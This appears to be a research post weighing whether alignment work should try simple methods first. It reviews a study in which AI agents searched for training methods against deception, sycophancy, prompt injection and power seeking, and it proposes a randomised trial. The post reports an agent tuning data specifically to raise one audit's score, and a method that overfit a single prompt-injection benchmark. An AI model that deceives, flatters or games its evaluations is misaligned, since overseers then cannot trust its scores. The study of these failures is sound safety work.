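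Earlier studies had found similar results in particular fields. Ellington and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of seven deep-learning models predicted the effects of genetic changes on cells better than simple baselines. In another, one-layer linear models beat more complex Transformer models at long-term forecasting on nine datasets.

If an elaborate model takes 60 days to build, and a quick program has a one-in-three chance of matching it, trying the quick program first could save the researcher 20 days on average. But if the quick program reaches 88% accuracy, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the elaborate model would reach 85% or 95%, and can safely stop only if 88% is good enough for the purpose. Anyone who needs the best possible score might build the elaborate model anyway.

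The one-in-three figure could also be too low for other research, because published models are mostly those that worked, and quick programs would probably have matched more of the ones that researchers gave up on. It could instead be too high, since the agent could read the published score for most tasks, which gave it a target, and its programs weren't always simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a valid score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

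The result is harder to apply to alignment because the agent wasn't allowed to use pretrained models. Alignment researchers usually start by prompting such a model or fitting a probe to its activations. They also often work on problems with no agreed score, while every task here had one.

### What the automated researchers found

In the most relevant alignment experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and Anthropic's blog has the work under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

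For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a model with each method and shared the results. The main score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result that the method closed, combined over several benchmarks. Each method also had to pass a check that it hadn't seriously damaged the model's general abilities.

Every method had to train in about 30 minutes on one GPU, so the winning methods were quick to run, but the two that the paper describes had many parts. The winner for deception closed 82% of the gap by fine-tuning the model on its own honest answers, using six kinds of training example. One kind included a false statement for the model to correct, and a matching kind included a true one, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. The winner for sycophancy used steering to make a less sycophantic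 version of the model, then trained the original to imitate it.

To find out which parts mattered for sycophancy, the researchers ran the search again with fewer methods allowed.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Plain supervised fine-tuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Plain supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL divergence term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
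| Any method | 26.4% |

Each search tried at least 150 methods, so the agents had plenty of chances to make plain fine-tuning work. This is evidence against relying on it for sycophancy, but not against trying it first, since one attempt takes half an hour. Only one search ran under each set of rules, so small differences such as 4.5% versus 6.0% may be due to chance.

The agents' methods became more complex over time on all ten problems, according to another AI model that rated them. Scores rose too, but this doesn't show that the added complexity helped, because the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed among methods from the same stage of a search. The best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a search. This doesn't necessarily favour stopping early, because the best score in any long search tends to rise quickly at first, whatever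 order the methods come in.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. It rates behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middling method therefore did about as well as the winner on these two problems, though it wasn't necessarily an early or simple method.

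In two further searches, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered surprising given the existing literature. This is nearly the opposite of starting with the obvious method, although the judge was told to ignore complexity. On sycophancy, the benchmark score was higher than in the ordinary search, but the winning method did worse in the audit. On power seeking, the benchmark score was about the same, and the method was much safer in the audit. Skipping the obvious methods didn't seem to lower the benchmark scores, but there was only one search per problem.

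An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. Training about 150 methods would take 75 GPU-hours, and scoring each one took more computing time. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. By then, five agents would have cost about $130, not counting their initial literature review.

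Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. But it does show how little time a failed attempt can take. An agent that spends half an hour on the wrong method loses much less time than a fellow who spends a month on it, so the order in which it tries methods matters less.

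In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had made a set of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Training on this set closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

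This is a striking result for a small dataset, but the agent had worked specifically to improve its score on that audit. Anthropic's full training has to do much more than reduce the audit's ten problems.

### A trial that could measure the saving

A fellowship could test the norm by randomising projects. Fellows would first choose a problem, name the method they most wanted to use and write down what result would be good enough. Half the fellows, chosen at random, would then have to spend their first week on prompting, probes and small fine-tuning runs, while the others started however they liked. The organisers would count the working days, including the required week, until each project had a correct result.

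Reviewers who didn't know which group a project was in would check the results on new data. Without this check, the trial could reward fellows for stopping at a false success. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents tried to improve the model's score on only one prompt injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but made the model worse on a second and barely changed its score on a third.

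The number of projects needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the time a project takes and δ is the average saving. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose that σ is 40 days.

| Average saving | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 28 |
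| 15 days | 112 |
| 10 days | About 250 |
| 7.5 days | About 450 |
| 5 days | About 1,000 |

A trial would need 224 projects in total to detect a saving of 15 days, almost twice as many as MATS's summer 2026 cohort could run if each of its 120 fellows had their own project. Many fellows in the comparison group would try simple methods without being told to. If half of them did, a true saving of 15 days would show up as an average difference of only 7.5 days between the groups, and the trial would need about 900 projects to detect it.

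A standard deviation of 40 days also means that the organisers would have to follow projects after the fellowship ends, because times that all fall within the 60 working days of a 12-week programme can't have a standard deviation above 30. Some projects would never produce a correct result, so the organisers should also record how many days fellows spent on methods they abandoned.

The trial could be smaller if two people worked on each problem, one in each group, because part of the variation comes from some problems being harder than others. If the two people's times had a correlation of 0.6, 45 pairs would be enough to detect a 15-day saving. But every problem would then take up two people's time.

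*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small study with a similar design, which measured whether working with an AI agent helps people reproduce published results. Five people worked on 20 papers in a random order. Two or three of them attempted each paper, at least one by hand and at least one with an agent. Nobody received a paper they had seen during paper selection. A study of the simple-first norm could use published alignment problems in the same way, as long as the participants didn't know which method had worked.

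It would be easier to run the trial on AI agents. Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar performance. Someone could replace the human idea with an instruction to try the simplest methods first. The agents would cost up to $960 per search, or up to about $215,000 for 224 searches, plus the computing time for training and scoring. This would measure whether the order of methods matters for agents that can try a new one every half hour, but the saving could be quite different for a person who needs weeks to build an elaborate method.
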